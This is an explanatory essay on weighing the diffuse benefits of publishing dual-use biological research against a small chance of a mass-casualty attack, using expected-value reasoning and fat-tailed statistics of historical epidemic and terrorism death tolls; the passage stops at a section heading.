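# Fat-tailed biological harms: can many small defensive gains outweigh a small chance of catastrophe?

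## The choice between small benefits for many and a small chance of mass death

People can use knowledge from biological research to prevent disease and, sometimes, to spread it. A laboratory method that speeds up vaccine work in thousands of places may also save a would-be attacker some trial and error. People must therefore decide whether to fund the work, publish the method, or let an AI model explain it to anyone who asks. The gain is usually a diffuse benefit, meaning many small improvements spread over many people. The danger is a mass-casualty attack, an unlikely event in which someone deliberately releases a biological agent that kills at least 1,000 people.

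The standard way to compare the two is by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The calculation is simple, but the values and probabilities are much harder to estimate, and much of the disagreement between people who favour openness and people who favour restriction is about those estimates.

### Dual use, information hazards and uplift

The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), applies the term "dual-use" to the products of peaceful and legitimate research that others may use to cause harm. These products include methods and technologies as well as facts. For example, a locksmith's manual helps locksmiths let people back into their own houses. It would also help thieves break in, but every page useful to thieves is also useful to locksmiths.

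The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of his examples is a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home. Bostrom also distinguished hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough to guide a well-prepared person. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to facts already in print, because an adversary has countless ways of doing harm to search through and learns from the discussion which of them experts fear. Publishing information can therefore add risk even when it is already public. Bostrom catalogued these harms but expressly did not try to weigh them against the benefits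 of information.

Weighing small benefits for many people against a small chance of mass death requires estimating the probability and size of the harm. WHO likewise treats a hazard as a risk only when someone takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

For knowledge that might help an attacker, the likelihood depends on uplift, which is how much a particular piece of information or tool raises the attacker's chance of success above what it would be without it. Suppose a beginner with a cookbook makes a good soufflé four times in ten, and a beginner with the cookbook and a video makes one five times in ten. The video's uplift is one in ten, not five in ten. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. It defines a model as uplifting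 novices if they perform better with it than with the internet alone.

### Who has to choose

Authors are the first to face this choice, and many seldom think about it. Most of the life scientists surveyed in *Unmet Expectations* (2025) had considered the risks of releasing information less than once a year. They also reported that career pressures discouraged them from considering these risks. Most thought their own work had little potential for harm, which may well be true of most work in biology.

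Journals get involved later, when the results already exist. In *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), WHO acknowledged that there is no international standard for analysing the risks and benefits of such research. Many editors check manuscripts anyway, but voluntarily and inconsistently.

In the United States, funders and the government now step in much earlier. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is roughly work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could have serious consequences for society, including information hazards. If a project might fall into this category, the scientist and a review committee at the same institution must complete a first risk-benefit analysis before they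 apply for a grant. A fuller assessment then goes to an independent review body. The policy only advises journals, saying that editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. Reviewers must weigh benefits against risks at several points, but the policy gives no formula for this and leaves the standards of review to guidance from the funding agencies.

Some infectious disease experts think the government gives too little weight to the benefits of research on dangerous pathogens. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Infection Control Today reported their warnings that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks.

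AI companies face the choice in a different form, because they provide knowledge through a model's individual answers, to people they mostly cannot identify. In 2025, several companies released models with stronger safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by the news agency AAP.

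### Expected value and the break-even probability

Expected value is an average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Leaving it therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 4 for taking the umbrella, 8 for staying dry without it and 2 for getting wet, the order of preference is the same, but leaving it now has the higher expected value, 4.4 compared with 4.

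The second version shows that ranking the outcomes is not enough. Nearly everyone agrees that a mass-casualty attack is worse than slower research, but the choice also depends on how much worse an attack would be and how likely it is.

For a disclosure, the simplest unit of value is a life. Let B be the number of lives that the disclosure saves each year, and p the yearly chance of an attack without it. The disclosure raises that chance by a small amount, Δp. Attacks vary in size, so let E[H] be the average death toll of an attack, with each possible toll weighted by its probability. Without the disclosure, attacks kill p × E[H] people a year in expectation. With it they kill (p + Δp) × E[H], while B people live who would otherwise have died. Subtract the first from the second and p drops out. The disclosure is worth making if

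B > Δp × E[H]

Under this rule, the decision depends on how much danger the disclosure adds, not on how dangerous the world already is. This holds as long as the disclosure changes how often attacks happen but not how large they are. If it made attacks deadlier or helped doctors contain them, the rule would need another term.

The rule also treats 3,000 deaths in one attack and 3,000 deaths spread over many years and places as equally bad. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, pointed out that governments normally take this risk-neutral approach because they can absorb losses that would ruin an individual, and that the US Office of Management and Budget requires expected values in cost-benefit analysis. The argument is weaker for a loss so large that no government could absorb it.

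The trouble is that nobody knows Δp. One way round this is to run the calculation backwards and ask how large Δp would have to be to change the decision. That figure is the break-even probability, the added yearly chance of attack at which the expected harm of a disclosure equals its expected benefit:

break-even probability = B / E[H]

Stewart and Mueller used the same method on airline security. The algebra is the same, even though a security measure costs money and reduces danger, whereas a disclosure saves lives and adds danger. They calculated, for example, that a second barrier in front of the cockpit door justifies its cost if the yearly chance of an otherwise successful attack exceeds 0.5%, or one attack in 200 years. The analysis produces a threshold probability, and the decision-maker, with expert advice, judges whether the real threat is above or below it. This is easier than estimating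 an exact probability, but the method helps much less when the threshold falls in the middle of the range that experts find plausible.

### A publication that saves 50 lives a year

Suppose a team publishes a laboratory method that makes useful work slightly easier. If 5,000 laboratories adopt it and together save 50 lives a year, each saves an average of one life per century, which nobody there would notice. The method would also help an attacker slightly. If we assume for now that every attack kills exactly 3,000 people, the method breaks even when it raises the annual probability of an attack by 50 / 3,000, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is one extra attack every 60 years.

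If publication adds 1% a year to the chance of attack, it causes 30 expected deaths a year and saves a net 20 lives a year. If it adds 2%, it causes 60 expected deaths a year, a net loss of 10 lives a year. These two cases would be very hard to tell apart from experience. Even at 2%, about four in five decades would pass without an extra attack, and during those decades publication would seem only to save lives.

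All these figures are illustrations, and in a real case people dispute all three inputs: the benefit, the added probability and the average harm.

The benefit is hard to count partly because it is so diffuse. It is also easy to overstate, because it should be compared with what would have happened without publication. If another team would have published the same method two years later, the benefit of publishing is only the lives saved in those two years. The same discount applies to the harm, because attackers would also have had the method two years later. Sometimes people disagree about whether there is any benefit. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two groups of virologists not publish their results on bird flu. Supporters said the findings would help health agencies watch for dangerous strains in nature, while opponents said the scientists were creating risks rather than addressing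 them. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) judged in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the arguments over publication had remained largely unresolved.

The added probability depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, what stops them now, and how much the new information would help them. Some analysts doubt that probabilities suit this kind of threat at all, because an intelligent adversary adapts. Stewart and Mueller replied that many terrorists are neither very intelligent nor very adaptive, and cited research on militants in Spain and the United Kingdom who planned badly and learned slowly. That reply is only partly reassuring for biological attacks, because clumsy attackers fail more often but may also gain the most from a clear explanation.

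The average harm of 3,000 deaths was chosen for convenience. Real epidemics vary widely in size, and if the distribution of death tolls has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are probable enough to dominate the average, E[H] could be far larger than the toll of a typical attack. If the average rises from 3,000 to 30,000, the break-even probability drops from 1.7% to 0.17% a year, even though the method still saves 50 lives and the attacker is no more capable.

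### Openness and secrecy as a single scale

Lewis and colleagues, biosecurity and risk researchers from Oxford and Johns Hopkins, argued on several grounds against treating the whole problem as a single scale from openness to secrecy.

Much biological information is dual-use to some degree, and much of it is only a small step beyond public results, so it does not divide cleanly into safe and dangerous. A discovery that looks benign may help an attacker, and an alarming one may prompt people to build a defence in time.

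The danger also depends on who might use the information. Lewis and colleagues reasoned that scientists can share an easily discovered fact widely when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably know it already or will soon find it, and defenders gain. Sharing the same fact can be risky when the likely attackers are many and unskilled, because most of them may be unable to discover it on their own. Δp in the formula therefore depends on the likely attackers as well as the fact, and the same paper can have a high Δp in one decade and a low one in another.

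Both openness and secrecy about biological threats can also backfire. According to Lewis and colleagues, Western powers inspired Japan's biological weapons programme when they publicly renounced such weapons in the Geneva protocols, because this showed Japan that they thought the weapons useful. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of toxin withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins appeared not to work against it. That decision severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the finding that existing antitoxins did not work. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to discover that the toxin was less dangerous than the researchers feared.

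Lewis and colleagues would ask three other questions. Can anyone foresee, before the work starts, that it is likely to produce hazardous information? How much would the information help good actors, and how much would it help bad ones? Which way of disclosing it would most disadvantage bad actors?

They offered some rules of thumb on the second question. Information is highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that is already widely available. If an attacker needs several pieces of information, the hardest one to find is the most dangerous to publish, and any one piece matters less while many others are missing. They also thought uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. That seems right for hazards whose worst case is a catastrophe. It fits less well with their own toxin example, where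 the worst outcome was more limited and the caution did some harm. They concluded that at least limited disclosure may have been the better course there.

The third question changes the calculation most because it introduces options between publishing and withholding. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a 2026 policy paper, recommends redacting particular details, delaying their release, and sharing high-risk data through secure platforms with different levels of access. Suppose, in the invented example, that full publication adds 2% a year to the chance of attack, while releasing the method only to verified laboratories would add 0.5% and still save 40 of the 50 lives.

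| Form of release | Lives saved a year | Added yearly chance of attack | Expected deaths a year | Net lives a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 50 | 2% | 60 | −10 |
| Verified laboratories only | 40 | 0.5% | 15 | +25 |
| No release | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The team should keep the method secret if it can choose only between the top and bottom rows, but not if the middle row is also available. However, the invented numbers favor the middle option, and the table leaves out the drawbacks of real restrictions. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), proponents of open access argue that restriction concentrates power and that wide access to capable AI systems may speed up the discovery of countermeasures. Lewis and colleagues conceded that partial measures may not hold up as science becomes more accessible.

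The options also narrow over time, which is why Lewis and colleagues put foresight first. Once people know a finding exists, arguing publicly about whether to suppress it draws attention to the finding, shows bad actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous, and rewards people seeking notoriety. In Bostrom's terms, people trying to contain a data hazard create an attention hazard.

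## Fat tails, and whether deaths from epidemics have one

In the invented example, every attack kills 3,000 people. Real outbreaks have killed from a few hundred people to well over 100 million. To replace 3,000 with a defensible average, an analyst needs a harm distribution, meaning the probability of each possible death toll given that an attack or epidemic happens. The upper end of that distribution, its tail, is the hardest part to estimate because there are very few events to learn from.

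### What makes a tail fat

Statisticians describe a tail by the probability that an event is at least as large as some size x. A tail is fat, in the strict sense, if this probability falls as a power of x once x is large:

P(X ≥ x) ≈ C × x^(−α)

X is the death toll, C is a constant, and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a fatter tail. Raising x tenfold multiplies the probability by 10^(−α), whether x goes from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 or from 1 million to 10 million. The table applies the formula to hypothetical events that each kill at least 1,000 people.

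| Tail exponent α | Chance of at least 10,000 deaths | Chance of at least 1 million deaths | Average toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.4 | 4% | 1 in 16,000 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | infinite |
| 0.62 | 24% | 1 in 72 | infinite |

The average is infinite when α is 1 or less because deadlier events then don't become rare fast enough to offset their size. When α is 1.4, events ten times as deadly are 0.04 times as likely, so each tenfold step in deaths adds only 0.4 times as much to the average as the step before, and the total stays finite. When α is 0.62, each step adds 2.4 times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. An infinite average means that the average of a longer and longer list of events never settles, even though each event kills a finite number of people.

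Papers report the exponent in different ways. Some give ξ, which is 1/α, so a larger number means a fatter tail. Others give the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, so a published exponent of 2.4 may mean an α of 1.4.

Human height has a thin tail. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) calculated how tall Americans would be if their heights instead followed a power law with roughly the real average. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), about 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, while 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

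Road deaths in a large country have a thin tail too. The yearly total comes from thousands of separate crashes, and a crash in one town does not cause crashes in the next, so random variation largely averages out. Because infections do cause further infections, Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, objected to comparing epidemic deaths with deaths from car accidents, heart attacks or falls from ladders. They thought such comparisons were common and harmful in policy-making.

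### Why the average of past events misleads

Thirty adults are enough for a fair estimate of average height, but estimating the average of a fat-tailed quantity takes far more data. In a commentary on pandemic forecasting, Taleb (2020) gave the example of a power law with an α of about 1.13, which corresponds to the "80/20" rule. Its average is finite, but it would take about 100 trillion observations to estimate that average as reliably as 30 observations allow for a bell curve.

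Most sample averages are also too low, because most samples contain none of the rare events that supply much of the true average. If α is below 1, the sample average tends to rise as the list gets longer, because a longer list has more chances to include an event deadlier than all the others. With α at 0.62, doubling the number of recorded events would typically raise their average toll by about half.

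### Seventy-two epidemics since 429 BC

Cirillo and Taleb collected death tolls for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which was then a few months old. The mean toll was 4.9 million and the median 76,000. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for almost two-fifths of all the deaths on the list. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza pandemic together account for nearly three-quarters.

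Cirillo and Taleb's first test was a maximum-to-sum plot. After each epidemic, in order of date, they divided the largest toll so far by the total of all tolls so far. If the distribution has a finite mean, this ratio must shrink towards zero as the list grows, because even the largest event becomes a negligible share of the total. For the heights of 72 people, the ratio would already be under 2%. In their table, the Plague of Justinian makes up about 85% of the total by the eighth century. The Black Death then becomes the largest event, with 65% of the total, and its share is still 39% by 2020. They read this as a sign that the mean is infinite. It is a weak sign on its own, since the ratio does fall and the theorem behind the test concerns lists of unlimited length.

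Cirillo and Taleb then used extreme value theory to estimate the exponent. They fitted a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, only to the 25 epidemics above a threshold of about 200,000 deaths. The fit gave a ξ of 1.62, or an α of about 0.62, well inside the range where an uncapped mean is infinite.

However, the standard error on ξ was 0.52, so the boundary value of 1 is only 1.2 standard errors below the estimate. Twenty-five epidemics are too few to rule out a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb conceded in a footnote that more data might yield a finite mean, but argued that the variance would still be infinite and the sample average still unreliable.

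They also tested whether inaccurate historical death tolls could have produced the result. They made 10,000 copies of the data in which each toll could vary by up to 20% either way, and ξ stayed above 1 every time. In another 10,000 copies they deleted between one and seven epidemics at random, and the tail remained very fat. The 20% range in the first check is rather narrow, since their own table gives a toll of 17 million to 100 million for the 1918 influenza.

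### Capping the toll at the world's population

An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, about 7.7 billion when Cirillo and Taleb wrote. The true mean must therefore be finite, even if every epidemic on record fits a power law with an infinite one. They handled this by converting each toll Y into a new number Z:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

L is the smallest toll in the data and H is the world's population. The formula barely changes tolls far below H, so the Black Death's rises only from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. A toll of 7 billion would become 18 billion, and a toll equal to the world's population would become infinite. The transformed toll, Z, has no upper limit, so they could fit an ordinary power law to it and then convert the result back into deaths.

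They called the resulting average the "shadow mean" because part of it comes from epidemics larger than any in the record. For epidemics above the 200,000 threshold, it was 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the sample. With the smaller epidemics included, the average for the whole list was 7 million instead of 4.9 million.

The physicist Álvaro Corral disputed this step. The formula is only one of many that stay within the cap, and *Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) compared several of them. Keeping the exponent at 0.62 and the population at 8 billion, Corral calculated the average toll of epidemics above 200,000 deaths under each formula. He slightly simplified Cirillo and Taleb's method, so his result for it differs from 20.1 million.

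| How the power law ends | Average toll above 200,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| Fades out gradually, on a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| Fades out gradually, on a scale of 8 billion deaths | 16.3 million |
| Stops sharply at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| Every toll above 8 billion counts as 8 billion | 29.9 million |
| Average of the recorded epidemics | 14.0 million |

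The bottom two models are close to each other, which helps explain why Cirillo and Taleb's figure is high. An uncapped power law gives some probability to impossible tolls above 8 billion, and their formula moves nearly all of that probability to tolls just under the cap. In the simpler version, about one in 700 epidemics above the threshold kills everyone on Earth, and that possibility alone adds about 11 million deaths to the average. Corral called this "unphysical", since nothing in the data justifies such a high chance of extinction.

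He thought the infinite mean was a distraction. The models in the table have the same exponent and differ only in how they treat the largest epidemics, yet their averages differ elevenfold. Too few epidemics that large have occurred to show which model is right.

### Whether the tail is a power law at all

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, had already asked whether the same 72 epidemics follow a power law. His main alternative was the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. A log-normal tail can look much like a power law over a wide range, but each tenfold step in size cuts the probability by a slightly larger factor than the last, and the mean is always finite.

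The log-normal fitted all 72 epidemics. The power law fitted acceptably only above about 33,000 deaths, which left 43 epidemics. A true power law also has a single exponent, but Corral's estimate of it, α, rose as he raised the threshold, as it would if deaths followed a log-normal. The estimate was 0.34 above 33,000 deaths, 0.45 above 360,000, and more than 1 at the highest thresholds.

He then generated artificial lists of 72 epidemics from the fitted log-normal and ran the same tests on them. Their maximum-to-sum plots looked like the real one. In the real data, a power law adequately described the 21 largest epidemics. In the artificial data, it adequately described the largest 23 on average, although no power law had generated them. Cirillo and Taleb's tests therefore cannot tell a power law from a log-normal with so few events.

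Corral concluded that a power law is possible but not established. He expected that other distributions, including the stretched exponential and the Weibull, would also fit well enough. His results do give Cirillo and Taleb some support. The fitted exponent hardly changed when he excluded all epidemics before 1485, including the Black Death, so their finding does not depend on that one event.

A log-normal tail is still dangerous. When COVID-19 had killed about 1 million people, Corral estimated the expected final toll of an epidemic that had already reached that size. The 18 historical epidemics with at least 1 million deaths averaged 21 million. The fitted log-normal gave an expected toll of 109 million, and an uncapped power law with α below 1 gives an infinite one. COVID-19 had caused more than seven million deaths by the end of 2023, according to *Universal behavior of the Covid-19 tails*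 (2024). That is below all three figures, but we can't tell from one event which is right, because most epidemics fall well below the average under any of these distributions.

Researchers who study other hazards have the same difficulty. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), an actuarial paper, lists pandemic deaths, cyber losses and some storm losses as cases where infinite-mean models fit better than finite-mean ones, but notes that no real dataset can prove an infinite mean. By contrast, *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) finds that deaths from climate disasters have a heavy tail but a finite mean.

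### A second dataset, with a different measure

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem that total deaths cannot exceed the world's population. It measures intensity, which is deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration in years. Intensity has no upper limit because an epidemic can, in principle, be arbitrarily short.

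They compiled 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 had a known duration and death toll. A generalised Pareto distribution fitted the intensities over almost four orders of magnitude, with a ξ of 1.40, equivalent to an α of about 0.71. The fit held up when they varied every figure by up to 50%, a stricter test than Cirillo and Taleb's.

This is the best independent evidence for a fat tail, but it does not confirm the exponent of 0.62. An epidemic that kills a million people in one year is ten times as intense as one that kills a million in ten years, so the exponent for intensity need not match the exponent for deaths. Marani and colleagues noted that relating the two would require knowing how size and duration vary together. Their curve also may not hold for the most intense epidemics. A reader who reanalysed the data reported, in a comment on the 2024 forum post *Can a pandemic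 cause human extinction?*, that there were too few of the most severe pandemics to fit a pure power law. The reader found that a power law with a cut-off fitted well and made extreme epidemics much less probable. The analysis was informal, but Corral found the same problem with the other dataset.

### Why contagion could produce a fat tail

If the records cannot settle whether epidemic deaths have a fat tail, the way epidemics grow may help. Deaths multiply over time, so small differences in growth rate become large differences in the death toll. Suppose two epidemics each start with 100 deaths a week, and weekly deaths grow by 20% a week in one and 30% a week in the other. After 40 weeks, the first is killing about 147,000 people a week and the second about 3.6 million.

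Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, pointed out that growth rates can have a thin tail while death tolls have a fat one. Let r be the growth rate, and suppose the probability that r exceeds some value y is e^(−λy), which is a thin tail. After time t the death toll is proportional to e^(rt). It exceeds x when r exceeds ln(x)/t, and the probability of that is e^(−λ ln(x)/t), or x^(−λ/t), which is a power law with an α of λ/t.

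Corral described another way to get the same result. In the simplest model of contagion, each case infects a random number of others, and the average of that number is the reproduction number. Below 1, large epidemics are exponentially rare. Above 1, an epidemic either dies out early by luck or keeps growing until it runs out of people. The model gives a power law, with an α of 1/2, only when the reproduction number is exactly 1. That value seems unlikely to arise by chance, but Corral suggested that governments and individuals may push the number down to around 1 by taking precautions once an epidemic has killed enough people.

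Recent theoretical work supports the mechanism but does not settle the exponent. *Extreme value statistics in a continuous time branching process* (2025) derives the distribution of the largest number of people infected at any one time. Its tail is exponential below the critical point and a power law with an α of 1 at the critical point. Real people do not mix at random, though, and some infect far more others than average. Corral noted that extreme superspreading would, counterintuitively, make the tail somewhat thinner. According to *Extreme outbreaks in non-Markovian epidemics on complex networks* (2026), the upper tail of outbreak sizes is still generally unknown for models with realistic contact networks and infection times.

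### Missing epidemics and modern medicine

Most of Cirillo and Taleb's data came from a Wikipedia list, and Corral showed how uneven it is. The list contains only one event between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the year 1485, the Black Death, but 11 since 2008. It is much more likely that chroniclers or compilers missed epidemics than that none occurred for six centuries. Corral easily found ten missing epidemics in Spain alone that had each killed more than 10,000 people.

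Larger epidemics are also missing from the list. *The Role of Indigenous Epidemic Folk Stories in Shaping Adaptive Disease-Related Behaviors* cites 880 epidemic years in China between 220 BC and 1949, and a plague under the Ming dynasty that killed 10 million people. That plague would tie for sixth place among the 72 epidemics on the list. Deleting epidemics at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, shows whether the result depends on a few entries, but it cannot correct for a list that is more likely to include a disaster than an ordinary outbreak.

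Even a complete list of epidemics would cover periods with very different medicine. Most of the people affected had no vaccines, antibiotics or intensive care, and did not know what caused their disease. Corral judged that statistics from earlier periods have limited use today. Marani and colleagues deliberately left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and therefore everything after 1945, so their exponent describes disease without modern medicine. According to *Global health 2050*, there were at least four influenza pandemics between 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19.

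Other changes work in the opposite direction. The world's population is about 20 times what it was in the fourteenth century, and infected people can cross the world in a day. When Cirillo and Taleb rescaled past tolls to today's population, the Black Death came to 2.7 billion deaths. That figure is doubtful because it assumes that a medieval plague would kill the same share of people now.

Simulations can estimate deaths under present conditions rather than past ones. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) modelled natural outbreaks under modern patterns of travel and health care. They estimated that, even with modern medicine, respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. But they acknowledged substantial uncertainty in the tail, and a simulation's most extreme results depend heavily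 on its designers' assumptions.

### From natural epidemics to deliberate attacks

All of these figures describe natural epidemics, and no one has a comparable record of deliberate biological attacks. The natural record is informative about one kind of attack, the release of an agent that spreads from person to person, because the later course of such an epidemic depends little on why it began. Infections multiply in the same way, the size of the population limits the death toll, and doctors and governments respond with the same tools.

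An agent that does not spread between people harms only those whom the attacker exposes, so the harm does not multiply and the main reason to expect a fat tail disappears. The natural record also includes only outbreaks that killed at least 1,000 people, so it cannot be used to estimate how often an attempt would fail. The harm from an attack also depends on the attacker's choices and skill. A skilled group might cause more harm than a typical natural outbreak and an unskilled one might cause none, and an exponent estimated from past epidemics accounts for neither possibility.

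Terrorism is a different comparison, because the attackers are human but mostly use conventional weapons. Clauset and colleagues analysed more than 10,000 attacks since 1968 that had killed or injured someone. The tail of the death tolls followed a power law with an exponent of 2.38 in their notation, which is an α of about 1.4, so the tail is fat but the mean is finite. They also adapted a standard model of where terrorism occurs to predict deaths. The worst attack it could produce killed fewer than ten people, whereas the attack on New York on September 11, 2001 killed 2,749.

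Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, then estimated how likely an attack of that size had been. They removed the attack from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, fitted several curves to the rest, and calculated the chance of at least one attack that large in the same period. A log-normal gave 11%, a stretched exponential 19%, and power laws 30% to 35%. The data could not rule out any of the three types of curve, so even with thousands of attacks to fit, the estimates varied about threefold, though none of them made an attack of that size very unlikely.

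The exponent also depends on which attacks one counts and on the fitting method. For international attacks alone, Clauset and Woodard's figure converts to an α of 0.93, just inside the infinite-mean range. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) compares two sets of fits for nine phenomena. The fits disagree for three of them, including terrorism, which the paper attributes to the narrow range of sizes in the data.

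Clauset and colleagues reported a separate exponent for chemical and biological attacks. It converts to an α of 0.5, lower than for any other weapon and lower than Cirillo and Taleb's figure for epidemics. This estimate should carry almost no weight. It is based on only 19 attacks and counts injuries as well as deaths, and one event, the sarin attack in Tokyo, accounts for 96% of the casualties. Clauset and colleagues noted that the database's figure for that attack is too high. Sarin is a chemical, so the attack provides no evidence about contagion.

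An analyst therefore has two imperfect comparisons for a mass-casualty attack. A power law with an α of 1.4, extended from the terrorism data, gives an average of about 3,500 deaths for attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, close to the 3,000 in the invented example. Cirillo and Taleb's average for epidemics above the same size is 7 million deaths, 2,000 times as many. The average for mass-casualty attacks depends mainly on how many of them would start an epidemic that spreads like those in the historical record. If only one in 100 did, and the rest resembled conventional terrorism, the average would be about 73,000 deaths, and those epidemics would account for more than nine-tenths of it.

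## How the choice of harm distribution changes the verdict

In the invented example, a published method saves 50 lives a year and breaks even if it raises the yearly chance of attack by 1.7 percentage points, assuming every attack kills exactly 3,000 people. Suppose instead that death tolls follow a power law with exponent α, starting at 1,000 deaths, the minimum for a mass-casualty attack, and stopping at 8.2 billion, roughly the number of people alive. The evidence is consistent with very different values of α. A value of 1.5 is close to the exponent for conventional terrorism, and 0.62 is the exponent that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to historical epidemics. Between them is 1, and at or below 1 the average death toll would be infinite without the cap.

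### Similar attacks, very different averages

With a cap, the average is finite whatever the exponent. If ℓ is the smallest possible toll and h the largest, the average of a power law that stops sharply at h is, in the form Corral gives,

E[H] = (α × ℓ / (1 − α)) × ((h/ℓ)^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − (ℓ/h)^α)

When α is exactly 1, this formula divides by zero, and the average is instead ℓ × ln(h/ℓ) / (1 − ℓ/h). For an α of 0.62, the first factor is 620/0.38, or about 1,632. The ratio h/ℓ is 8.2 million, and raising it to the power 0.38 gives about 424. Subtracting 1 leaves about 423. The final denominator is almost exactly 1, so the average is about 1,632 × 423, or 690,000 deaths.

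| Tail exponent α | Median toll | One attack in ten kills at least | Average toll | Break-even probability (a year) | Net lives a year if publication adds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,600 | 4,600 | 3,000 | 1.7% | +47 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 0.3% | +34 |
| 0.62 | 3,100 | 41,000 | 690,000 | 0.007% | −640 |

The median attack is only about twice as deadly in the bottom row as in the top row, but the average attack is 230 times as deadly. With an α of 1.5, the team should publish unless publishing causes more than one extra attack every 60 years. With an α of 0.62, the limit is one extra attack every 13,800 years.

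In the bottom row, publishing would probably turn out well, but it loses 640 lives a year in expectation. If publication adds 0.1% a year to the chance of attack, it causes about one extra attack per thousand years, and in that time the method saves 50,000 lives. Even with an α of 0.62, a single extra attack has only about a 9% chance of killing more than 50,000 people. The expected result is still a loss because that 9% includes a few attacks that kill hundreds of millions.

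### Where the average comes from

The average toll is a sum, so we can split it by the size of the attack. Each figure in this table is the number of deaths that attacks of a given size add to the average.

| Deaths in the attack | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,050 | 2,300 | 2,280 |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 850 | 4,600 | 18,600 |
| 1 million to 100 million | 85 | 4,600 | 107,000 |
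| Over 100 million | 8 | 4,400 | 562,000 |
| Average toll (rounded) | 3,000 | 16,000 | 690,000 |

Attacks that kill fewer than 10,000 people add roughly the same amount to the average under all three exponents, so nearly all the difference between their averages comes from larger attacks. With an α of 0.62, about four-fifths of the average comes from attacks that kill more than 100 million people, which are about one attack in 1,350. More than half of the average comes from attacks that kill over a billion, which are about one in 7,200. An analyst who knew everything about the smaller attacks would therefore still have to guess most of the average.

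### How much depends on the cap

If nothing can kill more than 100 million people, the average number of deaths for an α of 0.62 falls from 690,000 to about 128,000, and the break-even probability rises from 0.007% to 0.04% a year. The same cap lowers the average for an α of 1 from 16,000 to 11,500. For an α of 1.5, it lowers the average of 3,000 by only about eight deaths, so the choice of cap makes little difference if the tail is that thin.

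Corral thought the world's population was a poor upper limit for an epidemic's death toll, because epidemics don't infect everyone they could reach. In a simple model where each case infects one other person on average, the number of people within reach grows exponentially with the number of generations of infection, but the largest outbreaks grow only with the square of that number, so they infect a smaller and smaller share of the population. Real populations are also clustered in space. Corral concluded that the largest tolls should grow more slowly than the population, but could not calculate how much more slowly because the historical records don't include where each death occurred. It is also unclear whether a limit on natural epidemics would hold for a deliberate one.

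This estimate, like the epidemic averages, depends on how the distribution ends. The figure of 690,000 comes from a power law that stops at 8.2 billion deaths. It rises to 1.1 million if every toll beyond the cap counts as 8.2 billion, and falls to about 105,000 if the probability of large tolls fades out gradually on a scale of 82 million deaths. The sharply ending curves begin to differ above a billion deaths, and Corral calculated that a list of 72 epidemics would have only about a 1% chance of including even one that large.

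### Doubt about the distribution adds to the tail

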